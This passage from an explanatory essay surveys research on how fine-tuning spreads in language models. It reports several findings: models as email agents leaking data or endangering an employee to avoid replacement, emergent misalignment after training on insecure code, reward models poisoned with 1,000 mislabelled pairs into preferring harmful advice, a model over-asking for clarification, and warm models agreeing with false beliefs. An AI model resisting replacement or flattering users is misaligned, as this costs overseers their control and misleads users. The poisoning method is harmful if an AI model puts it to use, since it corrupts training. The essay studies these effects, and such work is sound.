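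Similarity between definitions correlated with the spread of training at only 0.05, while the best measures based on activations reached 0.45. Squaring these correlations shows that definitions accounted for a quarter of one percent of the variation in rankings, and activations for about a fifth. The highest correlation that any such measure could have reached was about 0.89, because these measures give the same similarity in both directions, while training can spread more in one direction than the other. For example, training on tact might raise honesty more than training on honesty raises tact. The asymmetry that troubled Tversky therefore explains little of what the activ ​ation measures missed, and most of it must have some other cause.

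The first answer is therefore partly right about language models. Training spreads more to similar values than to dissimilar ones, provided that we measure similarity inside the network. But an assistant's developers would still have to discover most of the spread by testing.

### What the wording of a value leaves out

The figure of 0.05 is awkward for the people who write documents such as the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution, because two principles that read alike may have different effects in training. Two of the 66 values illustrate this. One is to go ahead with clear requests instead of asking unnecessary questions. The other is to follow the guidance one has, without guessing at a person's unstated wishes, and to ask when unsure. Both definitions are about when to ask for clarification, so a comparison of texts would probably rate them as similar. But when the first invitation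 arrives that a stand-in program could accept, an assistant trained on the first value might simply send the program, while an assistant trained on the second would ask the woman.

Written values could still be useful, since each definition was only 10 to 25 words long and the program compared the texts without working out what anyone would do in a given case. A careful reader might do better. Human similarity judgments helped a simple learner in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, but nobody asked people how alike these 66 values are. When Liu and colleagues gave the same text program examples of answers that followed or broke each value, its predictions improved substantially. So a company that wants to know what else a principle will change should write examples of the behaviour and compare those.

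Such comparisons may also show whether a set of principles fits together. The researchers trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that went against those values into the model's conversations, as if the model had already given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values or kept going against them. Models held to their values better when the values in their set had more similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' definitions was not reliably correlated with this (0.12).

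### From one subject to another

Developers often collect preferences about one subject and hope the model will apply them to others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small, one-billion-parameter model to match the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions. Training on any one of eight topics brought the model's answers closer to the public's on nearly all the others. The gains were largest between topics that most people would call related, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

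Training the same model on a different task had an odder effect. Jo taught it to give the short answers that people give on the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess how a hundred people answered a survey question, such as what people read besides books. Afterwards the model often told only the first half of a joke, asking why the scarecrow won an award and then stopping. It also broke off about a third of its short stories. Most people would see little in common between survey answers and jokes, but the model had learned to stop early and carried that over to jokes and stories.

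In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on people's preferences among summaries of Reddit posts and then had them summarize news articles. With *direct preference optimization*, which learns straight from a fixed set of comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summary 89.9 percent of the time on Reddit and 58.1 percent on the news. With a method in which the model keeps writing new answers for a reward model to score, the figures were 62.6 and 58.8 percent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the fixed comparisons made the model over-specialize. That fairly describes the gap, but the two models did about equally well on the news, so the first model's extra skill on Reddit didn't carry over.

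Their test of safety needs similar care. They trained on comparisons of safer and less safe replies to requests about cybercrime, and report that refusing such requests did not transfer to requests about violence. With the method that scores new answers, the share of safe replies about violence rose only from 32.9 to 39.5 percent, but the share about cybercrime also rose only from 38.4 to 43.9 percent. The model had learned little about refusing cybercrime requests, and that small gain carried over fully to violence. When a stronger model supplied examples about violence as well, the share of safe replies there passed 95 percent with most methods.

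A single score can also hide a preference that has spread too far. Models trained on advice from a forum for engineers seemed to do just as well on cooking questions. But when a cook asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, one model explained that they keep the bird from sticking and burning and stop the dripping fat from starting a fire. An automatic judge that looked only for helpfulness did not penalise this. Instructing a judge to expect a cook's expertise lowered the win rates of models trained only on the engineers' preferences by three or four points.

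### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Similarity leaves much of the spread unexplained, and models may carry over the reason behind a lesson. Li and colleagues tested this by supplying the reason themselves. A model normally learns to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining) and is later fine-tuned. Their method, *model spec midtraining*, adds a stage between the two in which the model trains on invented documents that discuss how it is supposed to behave and why.

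Li and colleagues wanted a model to prefer affordable things in general, but the only conversations they gave it were ones in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could also reflect a fondness for American things, or just a taste in cheese. One copy of the model was first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by love of America. Both were then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

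The cheese conversations were identical, so they couldn't have caused this difference. In the Bayesian model, they supported both explanations equally, so the explanation that the documents had made more probable remained more probable. Copies trained on the documents and on ordinary instructions instead of the cheese conversations showed the same preferences, but more weakly. The documents seem to have determined which value the model generalized, and the cheese conversations strengthened its tendency to act on that value.

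This experiment is good evidence that giving a model a reason can change how far a preference generalizes when the examples alone leave that open. It is weaker evidence that models look for reasons unprompted, because the researchers wrote the reasons and put them in thousands of documents. It gives no grounds to expect that the woman's assistant, trained on her forty refusals without any explanation, would work out whether she wanted rest or time with her children.

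The method also reduced a more serious problem, misconduct by models trying to avoid being replaced. Li and colleagues wrote a specification for how a model should regard its own replacement, then fine-tuned on conversations of one question and one answer. They tested the models as email agents in a company, where each discovered that it might be replaced and could try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The rate of misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, left it at 48 and 14 percent. With far more fine-tuning data, this simpler approach matched the method in one of the two models, where both brought the rate close to zero.

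### Rules, explanations and more rules

A company could write its specification as a list of rules, or it could explain the values behind the rules and hope the model applies them sensibly. Li and colleagues compared these approaches by writing three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, and the second also explained why each rule exists. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second, to check that any benefit from the explanations didn't come merely from having more text.

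Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. They differed more in how often a model twisted a safety rule into an excuse for doing harm:

| What the specification contained | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

This moderately favours the second answer. A subrule can settle a case that its author thought of, such as whether an evening "workshop" counts as a meeting, while an explanation can also help with a stand-in program that nobody had heard of. But the subrules also helped in situations quite unlike the training conversations, so reasons are not the only thing that generalizes. The explanations also came from people who knew what they were trying to achieve. If a developer guessed wrongly why the woman wants her evenings free, an explanation would presumably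 spread the mistake just as effectively.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much less encouraging result from a related method. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents, including invented news articles and film plots, in which an AI system behaves well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI misbehaves, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three copies in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

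The stories had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions like those they were based on. The copy trained on stories about well-behaved machines chose the best answers, and the copy trained on stories about badly behaved machines chose the worst. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. In tests of ordinary chat, the two copies trained on stories scored about the same on all but two measures, and on one of those two the copy trained on stories about badly behaved machines scored higher. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

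The effect faded with distance, much as a generalization gradient would predict. The remaining effect on the chat tests fits a gradient less well, since the model trained on either kind of story behaved at least as well as the copy trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misconduct of any sort may have made the subject more prominent to the model, which made good behaviour easier to learn later.

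OpenAI's documents, like those of Li and colleagues, taught some reasons as well as conduct, because they included the AI's grounds for avoiding the alternative. Two other differences between the studies look more important. First, Li and colleagues wrote about the model's own specification, whereas OpenAI wrote stories about fictional systems, which a model might not take as a guide to its own conduct. Second, Li and colleagues followed the documents with conversations in which the assistant acted on the specification, whereas OpenAI followed them with mathematics and code. In the email tests, the documents and conversations together achieved far more than either did alone, so OpenAI may have left out a step that the documents needed to have much effect. The studies also differed in model, amount of text and later training, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

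A June 2026 study of Gemini 3 Flash fits this reading. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained the model on documents about Gemini having certain good traits and on conversations in which it displayed them. The conversations improved behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training. In one test, a second model played a therapy client with escalating delusions. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the conversations. But early versions trained on documents could list the desired traits when asked for important values, yet did not reliably show them in conversation. The team also spent weeks on documents that didn't help or that damaged the model's abilities.

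The Gemini team also ran into over-extension. They wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a question was too vague to answer. Each example was reasonable, but after training on them, the model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Gopher had made the same mistake with sums. If every example shows a vague question followed by a request for details, always asking for details fits the data perfectly, and it is easier to learn than telling vague questions from clear ones. Mixing in ordinary conversations, which supply the contrasting cases, helped with problems of this kind.

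### When a narrow lesson turns a model bad

*Emergent misalignment* is a startling case of over-extension, in which fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

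The security course matters because the code was nearly identical and only its apparent purpose had changed. Nadaf describes two possible explanations. In the first, training works like inference. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, and a model that infers this about the author will sound careless or malicious on every subject. In the second, training changes whatever parts of the network help to produce insecure code, and the effect spreads as a by-product because some of those parts also affect answers about dictators.

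If the inference account is right, this is a kind of extension by reasons, in which the model infers a bad reason for itself. Nadaf tested the idea by giving a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. These differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects, even before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during harmful fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model without harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

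Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also made the model worse than concentrating it on one. We would expect this if the model were making an inference from the data. Four bad answers about medicine suggest someone who is bad at medicine, but one bad answer each about medicine, money, sport and code calls for a more general explanation. Still, the evidence is mixed. Blocking the directions also removed the narrow bad behaviour, so it didn't teach the model to limit that behaviour to the context it was trained on. And in Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, the educational version of the code led to misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure version did, 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent.

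Other work gives reasons for caution about emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum. The most heavily downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. The upvoted answers don't suggest a malicious author, so part of the effect may be that new training weakens old safety training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length, and the quick cure disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research finding that measured rates of misalignment also shift substantially when different judges score the same answers, and it describes the cause of the broad effect as an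 open question.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained only on examples of bad code could fit them completely by writing bad code only when someone asks for code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) summarizes what Soligo and colleagues (2026) found about when models learn this narrow behavior. A model can learn it if training also penalizes changes to its answers on other subjects. Without that penalty, the model learns a general version that affects those answers too, because a general change to the network fits the data better than a narrow change of the same size. The general version also survives small disturbances to the network better.

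So the network is biased towards broad solutions, the opposite of the size principle's bias towards narrow hypotheses. Training favours the solution that changes the weights least, and becoming generally careless seems to require less change than becoming careless about one thing. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, but didn't find a solution that fitted the data equally well with less general harm.

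But the broad lesson is stronger on some questions than on others. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one set of models scored from 73 to 99 for harmlessness, depending on the question. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more the two sets of activations later shifted in the same direction. Similarity inside the network predicted part of the spread, as it did for the 66 values.

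### Reward models that come to prefer harm

Reward models, which score answers to help train other models, can be even more vulnerable than models that write answers. Puri and Prakash took a reward model that always scored sound advice above harmful advice and fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as better. They fine-tuned another copy on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, labelling the politer one as better. The table shows how often each copy then preferred harmful advice.

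| Subject of the test | After training to prefer harmful medical advice | After training to prefer polite medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99% | 22% |
| Home safety | 100% | 11% |
| Law | 97% | 13% |
| Sports | 95% | 10% |
| Careers | 86% | 9% |
| Computer security | 86% | 6% |
| Money | 83% | 3% |
| Relationships | 55% | 2% |
| Eight open-ended questions | 17% | 0% |

The order looks roughly like a gradient, since medicine and home safety both concern physical injury and relationships are less closely related, although law ranks ahead of sports. The drop is steepest for the open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, which don't ask for practical advice. In a copy trained on harmful financial advice, the preference spread even more widely, reaching 90 to 100 percent in the other seven subjects and 37 percent on the open-ended questions.

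The copy trained on politeness had not been trained to prefer harm, yet it preferred harmful medical advice in about one pair in five. The training cut the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones from 37 points to about 3.

A developer might not notice the damage. On a standard test of reward models, the two harmful copies lost only about five points overall and still scored higher than another well-regarded, unaltered reward model. An assistant trained with a damaged reward model would learn from its scores on every subject, including many that the harmful training pairs didn't cover. When Puri and Prakash trained ordinary language models on the same pairs, those models shifted much less. Models in the Llama family went from favouring the harmful answer in 25 percent of cases to at most 71 percent, compared with 88 to 96 percent for the reward model.

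### Good traits with bad company

Training a model on a harmless trait can still have harmful side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models make more mistakes, and that the increase is larger when the user has already stated a false belief. Suppose the woman is tired and writes that her Tokyo meeting is on Thursday, though the invitation is for Wednesday. An assistant trained to be warm may be more likely to agree with her, even though she would want the correct date as well as the warmth.

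Warmth may make a model less accurate because warm replies often open by affirming what the other person feels, which can lead to affirming what they believe. The Gemini team ran an experiment that partly tests this explanation. More than a fifth of their training conversations opened with emotional validation, so they removed those conversations and trained again. The new model opened 20 percent of its replies that way, down from 26 percent, but it confirmed a client's delusions about as often as before. Both versions did this much less often than a model without the special training, which left little room for improvement, and the test doesn't explain why warmth reduces accuracy elsewhere.

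The spread of training can also be beneficial. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training on a few positive traits improved behaviour on a wide range of tests, but also work in which training on a variety of good values made models more flattering. It is hard to tell from what a model is taught whether the side effects will be good or bad.

Training data that looks ordinary can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites business conversations that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out to increase dishonesty, and a dataset of outdated bird names that led a model to behave as though it lived in the nineteenth century. To find more cases, the researchers had programs search for small, ordinary-looking datasets that produce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting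 shutdown, and found 6,575. Although the search used only one small model, many of the datasets had the same effect on models of other families and sizes.

The researchers then showed machine learning experts a sample of 64 datasets, some more surprising than others, and asked them to predict a side effect. The experts were right 63 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86 percent of the time. Because the researchers were searching for surprises, these figures don't measure how often ordinary data has hidden effects. But they suggest that a developer who reads through the training examples and sees nothing wrong has learned little, and that a second reading by a capable model is worth the small expense. Even that model had an easier task than a developer would, because it didn't have to imagine every way that training on a calendar might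 change an assistant.
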